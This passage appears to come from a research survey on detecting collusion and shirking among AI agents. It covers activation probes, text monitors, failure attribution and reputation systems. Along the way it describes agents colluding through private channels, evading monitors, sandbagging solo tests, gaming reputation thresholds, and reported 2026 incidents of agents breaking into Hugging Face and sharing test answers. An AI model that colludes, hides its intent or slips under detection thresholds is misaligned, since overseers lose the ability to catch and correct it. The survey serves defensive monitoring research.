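The researchers therefore also calculate each agent's regret, which is the most it could have earned given what everyone else did, minus what it actually earned. The coalition's advantage is the average regret of the other agents minus the average regret of its members. If two partners have regrets of 0 and 1, and four other agents have regrets of 1, 2, 2 and 3, the advantage is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. Regret compares an agent with its own best option, so an engineer with few skills doesn't look like a victim just because it earns little. An honest agent with more power or an earlier turn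 could still have unusually low regret.

To control for such differences, the researchers ran each problem with and without the private channel, which linked two randomly chosen agents with ordinary instructions. The table gives the average change when the channel was present, with suspicion again rated from 0 to 5:

| Measure | Change | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicion rating, 19 models | +0.51 | 0.35 to 0.71 | 0.00002 |
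| Coalition advantage, 19 models | +0.31 | −0.52 to 1.19 | 0.25 |
| Suspicion rating, GPT-4.1-mini | +0.13 | −0.01 to 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Coalition advantage, GPT-4.1-mini | +2.18 | 0.07 to 4.30 | 0.02 |

Across the 19 models, the private channel reliably made the messages look more collusive, but it did not reliably give the pair an advantage. The pair's advantage rose in 11 models, which is weak evidence because 11 or more would show a rise by chance about a third of the time if the channel had no effect. The GPT-4.1-mini result, which uses 50 problems instead of 10, suggests a real effect. But the researchers chose that model because its advantage had already looked large, and they describe the result as exploratory.

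Nakamura and colleagues call plans that agents don't carry out "collusion on paper". Kimi-K2 agents that were told to form a coalition gained little, even when the researchers let them choose their tasks first, and they didn't take better options that were available to the coalition. A monitor that reads only messages would report these agents even though they achieved almost nothing, while one that measures only outcomes would miss that they had tried.

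The rise in suspicion may also partly reflect honest planning. In one case, an agent with ordinary instructions used the private channel to tell its partner which task it would take and suggest they avoid duplicates. The researchers acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of having another place to talk.

They also tested a monitor that read the private channel and reported any coordination on the public board. Among agents told to collude, the monitor cut the coalition's average advantage from 3.8 to 0.4 over 40 paired runs (p = 0.014). It was instructed to flag private agreements about who would take which task, whatever their effect on the other agents, so it could also flag helpful planning. The experiment did not measure the false alarm rate among honest pairs.

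Finding colluding agents would be harder for operators of live systems than for the researchers, who knew which two agents shared the channel and could run the same problem without it. In a group of six agents, an operator who didn't know which two were colluding would have to test all 15 possible pairs. A Bonferroni correction for 15 tests would raise the p-value for GPT-4.1-mini's advantage from 0.02 to about 0.32.

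## Can a monitor read collusion from an agent's internal activations?

Colluding agents may plan in a channel the monitor can't read and write nothing suspicious in public. A monitor with access to the agents' language models can examine the models' activations instead. Probes of these activations separated colluding groups from honest ones almost perfectly in their developers' tests. But when other researchers added honest agents that had refused the same instruction to collude, the published method couldn't tell them from colluders.

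### Training a probe

Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, trained probes on simulated committees. In each committee, four agents spend three rounds discussing a choice, such as which of two patients should get a donated liver, and then vote. The researchers ran each of 50 scenarios twice, once with four honest agents and once with two agents secretly instructed to push through the weaker option. Those two plan in a private channel before the discussion starts.

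When an agent finishes a public message, each layer of its model holds several thousand numbers. The researchers record these activations from the middle layers and rescale each number to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They label each record "colluder" or "honest" and fit a logistic regression, which looks for weights w and a constant b that make

probability of colluder = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · z + b)))

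high for colluders and low for honest agents. Here z is the list of rescaled activations, and w · z means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results. Dividing w by its length gives a direction d, and an agent's score is

s = z · d

Suppose there were only two activations and d were (0.6, 0.8). An agent with activations of 1.5 and 1.0 would score 1.7, and one with −0.5 and 0.5 would score 0.1.

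Training selects for whatever best separates the colluding agents from the honest ones. If every colluder has both received a secret instruction and decided to follow it, and no honest agent has done either, the probe may detect the instruction, the decision or a mixture of the two.

### From agent scores to a group alarm

Suppose the four agents score 1.7, 1.1, 0.1 and −0.1. Rose and colleagues tested five ways of turning the agents' scores or activations into one number for the group:

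| Method | What it uses | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Peak Suspicion | The highest score | 1.7 |
| Deception Split | Mean of the two highest scores minus mean of the two lowest | 1.4 |
| Asymmetry Probe | A second classifier that uses the variance, range and mean of the scores, and the Deception Split | 0.54, 1.8, 0.7 and 1.4 |
| Sorted Concatenation | A second classifier that uses all four agents' activations, joined in order of score | |
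| Activation Alignment | Average cosine similarity between pairs of agents' activations | |

If an unfamiliar topic added 2 to every score, Peak Suspicion would rise to 3.7 and might cause a false alarm, while Deception Split would stay at 1.4. But Deception Split assumes exactly two colluders, and a single honest agent with an unusually high score raises both measures. Rose and colleagues know of no method that is best for every coalition size and signal strength.

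### Results on NARCBench

Their benchmark, NARCBench, has two further parts that are not used to train the probes. One contains 36 scenarios of six other kinds. In a code review, for example, one agent submits code with a hidden security flaw and its accomplice comments only on style. The other part is blackjack, where one player counts cards and uses casual table talk to tell a partner when to bet more. Each pair invents its own signals, and in one pair the counter complained about the weather when the count was low.

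Rose and colleagues trained a separate probe for each of four backbones. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC among the five methods:

| Backbone | Committees | Other scenarios | Blackjack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.97–1.00 | 0.73–0.93 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.00 | 0.48–0.88 | 0.99–1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.95–1.00 | 0.58–0.86 | 0.76–1.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.91–1.00 | 0.56–0.72 | 0.40–0.99 |

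The highest scores overstate how well the probes would work in practice, because an operator has to choose a method before knowing what kind of collusion to expect. With Qwen3-32B, Activation Alignment was perfect in the blackjack scenario but no better than guessing in the others. With GPT-OSS-20B, it scored 0.99 in the blackjack scenario, while Deception Split scored 0.40.

On Llama, the backbone with the best results, Deception Split had an AUROC of 0.92 in the other scenarios but caught only 38% of colluding groups at a 1% false alarm rate. That false alarm rate is uncertain because there were only 36 honest runs. A 1% limit allows no false alarms in 36 runs, but a monitor with a true rate of up to about 8% could plausibly produce none either.

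The case for reading activations is strongest in blackjack, where the talk is meant to sound ordinary. When the researchers asked the language model Claude Sonnet 5 to look for anything suspicious, it flagged all 20 colluding games and all 20 honest ones. When they gave it a description of card counting and some examples, it classified all 40 games correctly. The talk therefore contained enough evidence, but only for a judge that knew what to look for. For a fairer comparison, the researchers gave Claude examples from the committees, which the probes had also trained on. It then caught 11 of the 20 colluding games with no false alarms.

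To keep the probe from learning superficial clues, Rose and colleagues varied names and writing styles, made some honest agents forceful, and gave all four agents the same final prompt. But the secret instruction remained in each colluder's standing instructions, which the model processes first, so the activations could still reflect it. They also trained a probe to separate two random halves of the honest agents, and it scored near chance. Neither half had received the secret instruction, though, so this check can't show whether the main probe detects the instruction or the decision to follow it.

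Agents that received the instruction and ignored it could have shown the difference. The researchers discarded 14 of the 50 collusion runs because the two agents either did not both vote for their target or showed no sign of coordinating.

### Honest agents that resemble colluders

Mohsin and Rahman built a benchmark around such agents. They reused the 50 committee scenarios with groups of three to eight agents, all running on Qwen3-14B. Any number from one agent to all but one could receive a private instruction, which arrived in one of the first three of four discussion rounds. These are the groups in the main committee test:

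| Group | What some or all of its agents receive | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Colluders | A secret instruction to push the weaker option, and a private channel if there are two or more | 1,000 |
| Refusers | The same instruction and channel, plus a note that they have decided not to take part | 300 |
| Honest coordinators | A private channel and an instruction to make sure the group examines the evidence | 600 |
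| Open advocates | A preference for the weaker option, which they may argue for if they disclose it | 150 |
| Groups under pressure | A public message that costs favour the weaker option | 150 |
| Ordinary groups | Nothing extra | 700 |

A second task, code review, has 1,476 episodes in which a board decides whether to accept a flawed change to a program. Mohsin and Rahman report 2,500 committee episodes in their summary, but the table above already adds up to 2,900. They wrote every instruction in five wordings and tested each probe only on scenarios and wordings it had not been trained on.

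They identify three pitfalls in earlier tests. The simplest is to score a group after it has voted. Collusion counts as successful only if every colluder votes for the target, so the vote reveals the answer. A rule that flags any group with a vote for the target reached an AUROC of 0.990 without reading any activations, but it detected no collusion before the vote. For two language models that judged the public conversation, the AUROC was 0.97 after the vote and 0.67 before it.

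In code review, honest boards sometimes approve the flawed change too. The rule still had an AUROC of 0.98 there, but it caught only 15% of collusion at a 1% false alarm rate, because some honest boards produced the same evidence as colluding ones.

Mohsin and Rahman write that NARCBench also scores its committees after the vote. Rose and colleagues' paper is unclear on this, since they describe taking the activations from the discussion rounds in one passage and from the final recommendation in another. The remaining results all use scores from before the vote and count both failed and successful attempts at collusion.

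### Refusers and colluders get the same score

Mohsin and Rahman retrained Rose and colleagues' probe on the new episodes with the original training method, which compares colluders only with the honest agents in the same group. The retrained probe had an AUROC of 0.46 for distinguishing colluders from refusers, about the same as guessing, and 0.60 for distinguishing colluders from honest coordinators. As a group alarm, it detected 6% of collusion attempts at a 1% false alarm rate.

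They also rebuilt AcMAS, which flags agents whose activations are far from a stored average of normal ones. At its own threshold, it flagged:

| Agents | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Colluders | 88% |
| Refusers | 85% |
| Honest coordinators | 76% |
| Ordinary agents | 19% |

The original code is not public, so this version may differ from the one Xu and colleagues tested. But the pattern is what you would expect from a detector that responds to private instructions regardless of whether the agent acts on them.

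These results show how differences among honest agents weaken a detector. The rebuilt AcMAS had an AUROC of 0.93 against ordinary agents and 0.57 against refusers. Against a mixture, the AUROC is the average of the two, weighted by each kind's share, so it is 0.75 if half the honest agents are refusers. Only the mix of honest agents differs across these three cases. In terms of the power calculations, the refusers make honest agents vary along the direction that the detector measures.

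Even if refusers are rare, an operator can expect many false alarms, because honest coordinators trigger them nearly as often as refusers do and many companies want their agents to coordinate. If half of a company's honest agents were instructed to compare notes in private, AcMAS would flag about 48% of all its honest agents.

A test that compares colluders only with ordinary agents is also too easy. Mohsin and Rahman trained a classifier on message length, speaking position, number of messages and group size, without access to the text or activations. It scored 0.88 when distinguishing colluders from ordinary agents, but only 0.54 when distinguishing them from refusers.

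### The instruction or the decision?

The obvious fix is to train the probe with refusers and the other look-alikes included among the honest examples. This refuser-trained probe separated colluders from refusers with an AUROC of 1.00. Used as a group alarm, it caught 86% of collusion attempts at a 1% false alarm rate. At that threshold, it flagged 5% of refuser groups. These accounted for roughly 15 of the 19 false alarms, although only 16% of the honest groups were refuser groups.

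Yet the refusers' instructions contain an extra sentence saying that they have declined, so the probe could succeed by detecting the instruction and the absence of that sentence. To test this, Mohsin and Rahman ran the same messages through the model again without the instruction or the private conversation. The inputs then differed only in the agents' public words, and the AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61.

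This was the largest of the four drops measured. The AUROC fell to 0.75 in code review, 0.77 with Qwen3-32B and 0.80 with Mistral-Small-24B, so some information about the agents' conduct remains. Removing the instruction also makes the inputs differ from the probe's training data, which could by itself explain part of the drop.

Another comparison is between groups that all received the colluders' instruction. In some of them, the agents made no private deal and didn't vote for the target. The probe flagged 59% of these groups, compared with 90% of the groups that acted on the instruction. When the monitor checked scores after every round, its alarm usually went off in the round when the agents received the instruction.

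Applying the subset scan from the previous section to these scores also identified the colluders almost perfectly, without requiring their number in advance. Mohsin and Rahman attribute this mostly to the probe's ability to detect which agents had received the instruction.

A probe that detects an instruction to collude can still be useful. If an attacker has slipped a message into the agents' input, the operator would want to know even if every agent refused. Cutting off a colluder protects the group, but the operator should not respond the same way to an agent that refused, since it did what the operator wanted.

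### Evidence that never reached the messages

Before the vote, the best text monitor in the committee test caught 25% of attempts at a 1% false alarm rate, compared with 86% for the probe. Some of this gap may exist because a text monitor can't find evidence that isn't in the text. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued for the target in public before the vote. The probe caught 77% of these attempts.

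To estimate how much a monitor could learn from the public record, Mohsin and Rahman had a language model label which option each message supported. Its labels matched the majority view of three people on 97% of a sample of 60 messages. They then trained a classifier on every agent's position in every round. It caught 5% of attempts in the committee setting and 36% in code review.

They treat these figures as an upper bound for any reader of the public record. That bound can't be right for the committees, because the 25% came from a language model that read only the public conversation, and two classifiers trained on the agents' words caught 18% and 20%. The wording of the messages must contain clues beyond which option they support. Still, much of the probe's advantage comes from access to the instruction, which a text monitor would also find if it could read the agents' prompts.

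### Agents that choose for themselves

To train a probe on the decision alone, the researchers ran 900 more episodes in which they told agents to collude and added that the choice was theirs. By a loose definition, 1,802 agents joined in and 560 refused. Since all the agents had the same prompt, a probe trained to separate the two groups can't rely on the instruction.

| Test | Refuser-trained probe | Choice-trained probe |
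|---|---|---|
| Colluders against refusers, AUROC | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| The same with the instruction removed, AUROC | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Agents that chose to join against those that chose not to, AUROC | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Attempts caught at a 1% false alarm rate | 86% | 45% |

The choice-trained probe shows that activations carry some information about the decision itself, but it is a weak monitor. If one group in 100 colluded, only 31% of the probe's alarms at this threshold would be correct.

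The probe's performance also depended on which honest agents were in its training data. It caught 19% of attempts when trained only on agents choosing whether to collude. Adding honest groups that had not been instructed to collude raised this to 30%, and adding agents that chose whether to coordinate for an honest purpose raised it to 45%. These additions were exploratory, so the 45% figure needs to be confirmed on new data. Adding more examples of agents that joined in collusion hardly helped. The worst false alarms were still on agents coordinating for an honest purpose, which suggests that the probe partly detects private agreement, whether or not it is harmful.

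### A goal trained into the weights

A model can also acquire a goal in training, with no instruction in its prompt. Mohsin and Rahman fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-14B on the replies of agents that had colluded, after deleting the instruction to collude from the training text, and another copy on the replies of honest coordinators. They then tested both copies and the original model on ten new scenarios, using the same honest prompt for all three. The copy trained on colluders voted for the weaker option 96% of the time, while the other two models never did.

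The refuser-trained probe separated the colluding copy from the honest one with an AUROC of 0.995, and the choice-trained probe reached 0.93. A text classifier trained on these episodes reached 0.81. The probes still scored 0.99 and 0.89 when tested only on messages written before any colluder had argued for the target in public. A probe trained only on agents with an instruction in the prompt can therefore detect more than that instruction.

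Turning these scores into an alarm was harder. At the threshold set on the earlier committees, the refuser-trained probe flagged every group with the colluding copy, but also 21% of groups with the honest copy and 28% of those with the original model. The choice-trained probe flagged no honest group but caught only 14% of the colluding ones. The probes may also be detecting the colluders' writing style, which the fine-tuned model could have learned along with the goal.

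Mohsin and Rahman conclude that the probes mostly detect a collusive goal that the agent holds and hasn't refused, wherever it came from. In a supporting experiment, removing the probe's direction from the colluders' activations as they wrote lowered the success rate from 41% to 26%, while removing a random direction left it at 43%. The direction seems to play some part in collusion but isn't enough to cause it, since adding it to refusers didn't make them collude.

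### Thresholds under new wordings and tasks

The false alarm rate guaranteed by a conformally calibrated threshold no longer held when the wording of the instructions changed. Honest agents with a private instruction scored higher than expected when the probe had not been trained on that instruction's wording.

Mohsin and Rahman fixed this by setting the threshold on another wording that was new to the probe, so that the calibration scores shifted in the same way. The actual rates were then 1.0% and 5.6% for targets of 1% and 5%. This works if the next wording is about as unfamiliar as the one used for calibration.

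A change of task had a similar effect. A probe trained on one task ranked groups on the other almost as well, with an AUROC of 0.994 when trained on committees and tested on code review, and 0.966 the other way. But a threshold meant to give 1% false alarms gave 2.5% in one direction and 4.0% in the other. An operator can correct the threshold using honest runs of the new task.

Telling agents about the monitor can also shift their scores. One version of the group alarm normally caught 87% of attempts. It caught 71% when the researchers told all the agents that a monitor was reading their internal state, and 55% when they also told the colluders to evade it. Nearly all the scores fell together, so resetting the threshold recovered much of the loss. Training agents to beat the probe would be a harder test, which the researchers did not run.

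### Collusion that nobody asked for

Every colluder so far had been instructed to collude or had learned from agents that had. Both teams also tried their probes on a task by Xinrui Shi and colleagues in which collusion can arise unprompted. Two agents check each other's work over ten rounds. A fault cuts their messages short, so neither can check properly, but sometimes they approve the work anyway.

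Rose and colleagues recreated the task and found such approvals in 229 of 480 rounds. Their five methods had AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.73, and three of them were no better than guessing. Claude Sonnet 5 found an explicit mention of colluding in only 2 of the 229 rounds. In some of these rounds, the agents may have just judged the work badly rather than colluded.

Mohsin and Rahman's probe scored 0.50 on the episodes that Shi and colleagues released, while a simple word-counting classifier scored 0.89. Mohsin and Rahman explain that the agents in those episodes discussed the collusion openly. Neither team's probe reliably detected unprompted collusion, and the results don't settle whether text is enough to reveal it, because the two teams used different runs and looked at different parts of the record.

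### Which operators could use such a probe

According to Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?*, which describes Rose and colleagues' work, the probes are relatively cheap and simple to run. They require access to activations, which developers have for their own models, as does anyone running a model with published weights. A company that rents its agents' models would depend on the provider to run the probe, and an outside auditor would need permission.

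The evidence also comes from fairly small models, with 14 to 70 billion parameters in most tests, and from simulated committees and code reviews. Mohsin and Rahman's findings on refusers come from a single preprint, and one person wrote all its scenarios and wordings apart from the reused committee cases. They published their code and episodes and preregistered several tests, so other researchers can check the results.

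In both benchmarks, all the agents in a group run on the same underlying model. A company whose coding agent and billing agent run on different models would need a probe for each model, and would have to put the probes' scores on a common scale before combining them into a group alarm.

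## How can a monitor tell which agent failed to cooperate?

When an agent doesn't do its share of joint work, the operator may notice only that the group succeeds less often. Suppose three agents each complete their part of a job with probability 0.9, and the job succeeds only if all three parts do. The team then succeeds 73% of the time. If one agent shirks and its chance drops to 0.5, the team's rate falls to 41%. Over 50 jobs, that means about 20 successes instead of 36, which is strong evidence that an agent is shirking. But the team's success rate is the same whichever agent shirks, so observing more jobs won't identify it.

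The operator can separate them by giving two-part jobs to each pair in turn:

| Who works | Nobody shirks | A shirks | B shirks | C shirks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 73% | 41% | 41% | 41% |
| A and B | 81% | 45% | 45% | 81% |
| A and C | 81% | 45% | 81% | 45% |
| B and C | 81% | 81% | 45% | 45% |

With 10 jobs per pair, the pair without the shirker has the most successes 89% of the time, and with 20 jobs per pair, about 98%. If the agents' chances are independent, the operator can also calculate each agent's own success rate from the pairs' rates:

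A's rate = √(AB × AC / BC)

If A is the shirker, this gives √(0.45 × 0.45 / 0.81), or 0.5. The formula works no matter how many of the three agents shirk, but it fails if an agent works harder with some partners than with others, or shirks only in larger groups.

If the job can't be split, the operator can replace one agent at a time with a spare known to succeed 90% of the time. Replacing the shirker brings the team's success rate back to 73%, while replacing either of the others leaves it at 41%.

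### Shirking and low ability

An honest agent that can do its part only half the time produces the same table. To tell the two apart, the operator needs to know what the agent can do when it tries.

A monitor can test the agent alone. An agent with a true success rate of 0.9 gets at least 15 of 20 solo tasks right 99% of the time, while one with a rate of 0.5 does so only 2% of the time. If an agent gets at least 15 right alone but succeeds only half the time in the team, the monitor has reason to suspect it. A low solo score is weaker evidence of what the agent can do, because it may be doing badly on purpose to hide its ability.

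A monitor can also compare an agent's success rate with its past rate. If agent A succeeded 90% of the time last month and 50% this month, it probably hasn't always been weak. But its tasks may have become harder, or a developer may have updated its backbone, so the operator should check whether other agents with the same tasks and backbone declined too.

A monitor can help separate low ability from shirking by checking the agent's work on a second task that requires the same skill but gives it no reason to shirk. Suppose a billing agent matches payments to invoices for its own accounts and for a shared year-end report. If it gets 50% right in both, it is probably bad at matching. If it gets 90% right in its own accounts but 50% right in the report, low ability is unlikely to explain the errors in the report.

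### Moral hazard in teams

The economist Bengt Holmström (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, studied shirking in human teams whose partners can observe their joint output but not one another's effort. He showed that, under fairly general conditions, no way of dividing the whole output among the partners gives each of them a reason to work as hard as the team needs. For example, suppose the three-part job is worth 100 and the agents split the proceeds equally. Shirking reduces the team's proceeds by 32 on average but the shirker's share by only 11, so an agent gains by shirking if the effort would cost it 15.

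In Holmström's remedy, an outside party penalises the whole team when output falls short, so each partner bears the full cost of its own shirking and nobody has to identify the shirker. An operator could similarly replace all three agents after a run of failures. This would remove two honest agents along with the shirker, and the threat of replacement would deter only an agent whose aims give it a reason to avoid being replaced.

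Punishing only the likely shirker requires results that differ according to who shirked. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Eric Maskin (1994) made this precise in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, with a condition called pairwise identifiability. For agent i, write down a matrix Πᵢ with one row for each action i could take. Each row lists the probabilities of the possible outcomes if the other agents do as they should. Then stack the matrices of agents i and j to get Πᵢⱼ. Their deviations are pairwise identifiable if

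rank(Πᵢⱼ) = rank(Πᵢ) + rank(Πⱼ) − 1

The rank of a matrix is the largest number of rows you can pick so that none is a weighted sum of the others. The 1 accounts for the row in which neither agent deviates, which appears in both matrices.

In the three-agent team, every agent's matrix has the rows (0.73, 0.27) for working and (0.41, 0.59) for shirking, so its rank is 2. The stacked matrix needs rank 3, but it also has rank 2 because it repeats the same two rows. Even if some agents mattered more than others, a record of only success and failure could not reach rank 3 because it has just two columns. For example, suppose the team's success rate fell to 30% when A shirked and to 50% when B shirked. If A shirked about 53% of the time, the rate would also be 50%, so the monitor could not tell this from B shirking every time. The results of the rotating pairs have enough different outcomes to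 satisfy the condition.

Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin show that when the condition holds, along with some technical ones, sufficiently patient players can sustain almost fully efficient cooperation. The players do this by shifting future rewards from whoever is more likely to have deviated to the others, instead of punishing everyone.

### Reading the logs of a failed run

Operators of language model agents usually have logs of what each agent wrote and did, as well as the team's result. Researchers call searching these logs for the cause of a failure "failure attribution". Who&When, a benchmark published in 2025, contains failed runs by teams of agents in which experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. Agent-level accuracy is the share of these runs in which a method identifies the marked agent, and step-level accuracy is the share in which it identifies the marked step.

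The benchmark's creators reported step-level accuracies of 25.5% on one part of the data and 8.8% on the other. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AgenTracer*, then trained a small model specifically for this task. These are their results when the method doesn't receive the correct answer to the team's task:

| Method | Agent, hand-designed teams | Step, hand-designed teams | Agent, automatically built teams | Step, automatically built teams |
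|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 53% | 7% | 65% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50% | 19% | 51% | 39% |
| AgenTracer-8B | 64% | 21% | 64% | 37% |

The small model's clearest advantage is in identifying the agent at fault in hand-designed teams. It identified the step where the error occurred in only one more of the 58 runs with those teams than Claude Sonnet 4 did, and it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4 at this on the automatically built teams. Methods developed since the benchmark appeared have raised scores on it, but Naagarajan and Streif (2026) note in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* that researchers disagree about how much of the gain is real.

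Newer language models have improved too, but not enough to reliably identify the agent responsible. On another set of failed runs, *CatchBench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 named the decisive step 45% of the time, compared with 21% for the best rule based only on the run's structure. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 still missed it in about half of the runs.

Some of the remaining disagreement may be legitimate. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a failed run often has several steps that a reasonable expert could blame. When the researchers accepted more than one answer and sampled a language model repeatedly, its answers matched the experts' range of views well.

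### Labels that a simple rule can guess

A method can score well on such benchmarks without analyzing the run. Naagarajan and Streif tested a rule that always attributes the failure to the last step, and it was right 67% to 96% of the time on their data.

They built much of that data from simulated customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop. In most of the failures, the agent gave up, for example by handing the customer to a human. The goal was still reachable when it stopped, so no earlier step had made the failure unavoidable, and by convention the label marked the point where the agent gave up. Naagarajan and Streif then used the simulator to search for a true decisive step, meaning the earliest database change after which the correct actions could no longer produce the right result. They found one in only 66 of 596 failures. On those 66, blaming the last step did little better than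 chance.

They recommend reporting a method's accuracy minus that of the best rule that uses only a step's position. The methods they tested did no better than that rule on failures where the agent gave up, although several published systems still clearly outperformed it on other data.

Looking for a decisive step is a poor way to detect defection, because shirking is usually an omission. If agent A checks half as many invoices as it should all week, there may be no single step to blame. The operator may not notice that the run failed. When Naagarajan and Streif asked a language model whether each run had succeeded, its AUROC was 0.43, because an agent that gives up can sign off as politely as one that finishes. Measuring how far the agent's activations were from those in successful runs gave an AUROC of 0.79, and counting steps gave 0.72. But on failures without any tool error, the activation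 measure reached only 0.62.

Researchers can get more reliable labels by causing the failures themselves. *Who&When Pro* created 12,326 failed runs from successful ones. It replayed each successful run exactly up to a chosen step, inserted an error there and let the agents continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), *Who&When Pro* kept only the runs that then failed, so the inserted error is known to have affected the outcome.

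Inserted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found cues in the benchmark *Who&When Pro* that help predict the label. It also found that a classifier that read one turn at a time tied with GPT-4.1 on AFTraj, a benchmark that mixes both kinds of failure. The classifier did better than GPT-4.1 on the inserted errors but worse on the natural ones, so the overall result depends on the mix.

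### Replaying a run with one action changed

The operator can test who was responsible without asking an expert, by restoring the state before a suspect action, replacing that action and letting the run continue. If the team now succeeds, the original action mattered. Zhang and colleagues labelled much of their training data this way. They gave a language model the correct answer, had it propose a better action at each step in turn, and marked the earliest step whose correction made the run succeed.

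A rescued run can also be luck, because language model agents rarely behave identically twice. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, therefore compare each correction with a placebo:

repair = success rate after the new action − success rate after repeating the original action

The researchers estimate both rates from five continuations by the same agent. They tested the method on 62 failed runs by single agents in the simulated back office of an online shop. When they repeated the agent's own action at a random step as a placebo, the agent went on to succeed 28% of the time. Without the placebo, a useless correction would have received credit for those successes.

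In one run, an agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries and failed because its final email was missing or incomplete. Seven of the 13 models tested replaced the email with one that led to success in all five continuations. The original led to success in one of five, so the repair was 80 percentage points. Two other models had the agent look up an order nine steps earlier, which gave a repair of 60 points. Another changed a refund, which reduced successes from three in five to none.

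The best model's repair averaged 51 points over all 62 runs, but no difference between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Forcing one model to correct the last step reduced its repair from 45 points to 28, so the last-step rule, which does so well against human labels, would be a poor way to fix these runs. That model was also better at explaining failures afterwards than at preventing them, since its repair was 31 points when it watched the same 62 runs as they happened and could intervene once.

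In the email case, corrections at two different steps could make the run succeed. In a team, different agents might take those steps, so a successful correction doesn't show that one agent alone was responsible. Replay also requires the operator to restore the environment to an earlier state, which is difficult if the agents have sent real emails or made real payments.

To measure an agent's effect on a team's result, the operator can change only that agent's contribution. The survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a method, C3, that keeps the history up to one agent's decision, tries other messages or actions by that agent, and measures how the team's result changes.

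Suppose replay could tell perfectly which parts of the three-agent job had failed. If A were shirking, it would find the following among the failed jobs:

| What replay finds | A shirks | Nobody shirks |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting A alone rescues the job | 68% | 30% |
| Correcting B alone or C alone rescues it | 15% | 60% |
| No single correction rescues it | 17% | 10% |

Honest agents also make mistakes, so one failed job isn't enough to accuse A. But in an honest team, there is only about a 3% chance that the same agent would be solely at fault in at least seven of ten failures.

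When no single correction is enough, the operator can divide the blame using Shapley values, which average the effect of correcting an agent over every possible order of corrections. If A and B both failed, the job succeeds only after the second of them is corrected. Each comes second in half of the orders, so each gets half the blame, and C gets none. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) applies Shapley values to interacting steps in a run, but validates the method only on synthetic examples.

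The result of a replay also depends on which agent supplies the replacement action. *Causal Agent Replay* draws a new action from the same agent, which can reveal an unlucky choice but not a habit. Suppose A completes its part only half the time because it is shirking. A new attempt by A will also succeed half the time, while a capable agent would succeed 90% of the time and reveal A's shortfall. The shortfall would be just as large if A were honest but weak, so the operator still has to find out what A can do when it tries.

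### Reputations that an agent can exploit

If an operator can rate each agent's own contribution, it can add up the ratings over time. Kantert, Edenhofer and colleagues (2015), in *Detecting and Isolating Inconsistently Behaving Agents using an Intelligent Control Loop*, studied this in a simulated computing grid, where agents process one another's jobs. Agents receive good ratings for accepting work and bad ones for refusing it. An agent's reputation is

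sum of its ratings / sum of their sizes, ignoring signs

If all ratings are the same size and 80% are good, the reputation is 0.8 − 0.2, or 0.6. Agents prefer to work for those with good reputations.

"Cunning" agents work until their reputation is high, refuse work until it falls to a lower limit, and then resume. The lower limit is still high enough for others to accept their jobs. With 50 cunning agents among 100 cooperative ones, the cooperative agents finished their jobs 5.3 times as fast as they would have alone, down from 11.7 times with no cunning agents.

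A central manager grouped the agents by who trusted whom, and found the cunning group in all 100 simulations. Agents could then refuse work from anyone whose ratings were inconsistent. Consistency is near 1 if an agent's ratings are nearly all good or nearly all bad, and much lower if they are mixed. It averaged 0.9999 for cooperative agents and 0.06 for cunning ones. By the end of the simulations, cunning agents were finishing jobs more slowly than if they had worked alone.

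By the paper's formulas, the new consistency measure depends only on an agent's reputation, because the weighted share of good ratings determines both. The rule therefore in effect requires an almost perfect reputation. That works in the simulation because the cooperative agents are alike and almost never receive a bad rating. But an honest agent on an unreliable computer would get mixed ratings, as a cunning agent does, and the others could refuse its jobs too. The order of the ratings could help tell the two apart, because a cunning agent's bad ratings come in long stretches, while those of an honest but unreliable agent would be more scattered.

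*DART* rates language model agents by checking each one's output, for example against a known answer or a set of software tests, so it doesn't have to work out from a joint result who was responsible. Each task gets an anomaly score between 0 and 1. Failure counts for 30% of the score, poor quality for 25%, a failed check for 25%, and lateness and a mismatch between the agent's skills and the task for 10% each. The system permanently isolates an agent when its average score over its last five tasks reaches 0.65.

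In the test with 19 honest agents and three planted attackers, the attacker that corrupted everything lasted two rounds after it began, the one that corrupted 70% of its outputs lasted 11, and the one that corrupted 60% lasted 20. If a corrupted task scores 0.8 and a good one 0.1, four corrupted tasks out of five average 0.66, which is enough for isolation, but three average only 0.52. An attacker that corrupts 60% of its tasks at random will eventually corrupt four out of five, but one that always corrupted exactly three in five would never reach the threshold. The developers acknowledge that an attacker that understood the system could stay below the threshold this way, but they didn't test one.

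The system isolated no honest agent in this small test, but the developers' separate simulations show the trade-offs of stricter settings. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 reduced the average delay to about seven rounds, but the system then isolated 13% of honest agents. Averaging over 20 tasks instead of three made the scores more stable but increased the delay from 6 rounds to 48.

The score also mixes effort with ability and luck. An honest agent loses points for failing a hard task, and for accepting one that doesn't suit its skills. An operator should therefore compare an agent's record with those of other agents on tasks of the same kind and difficulty before isolating it permanently.

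## What have incidents with large groups of agents shown about detection?

Researchers planted most of the misbehaving agents in the tests described so far, so they knew what to look for. In 2026, three large groups of agents misbehaved without being told to. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, thousands of agents used a German wiki to share test answers, and some of Google DeepMind's agents cheated in a mathematics experiment. In the published accounts, the evidence came from security alerts, stolen credentials, public web pages and complaints by other agents. None of the accounts mentions a detector that compared the agents with one another.

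### Warnings before the attack on Hugging Face

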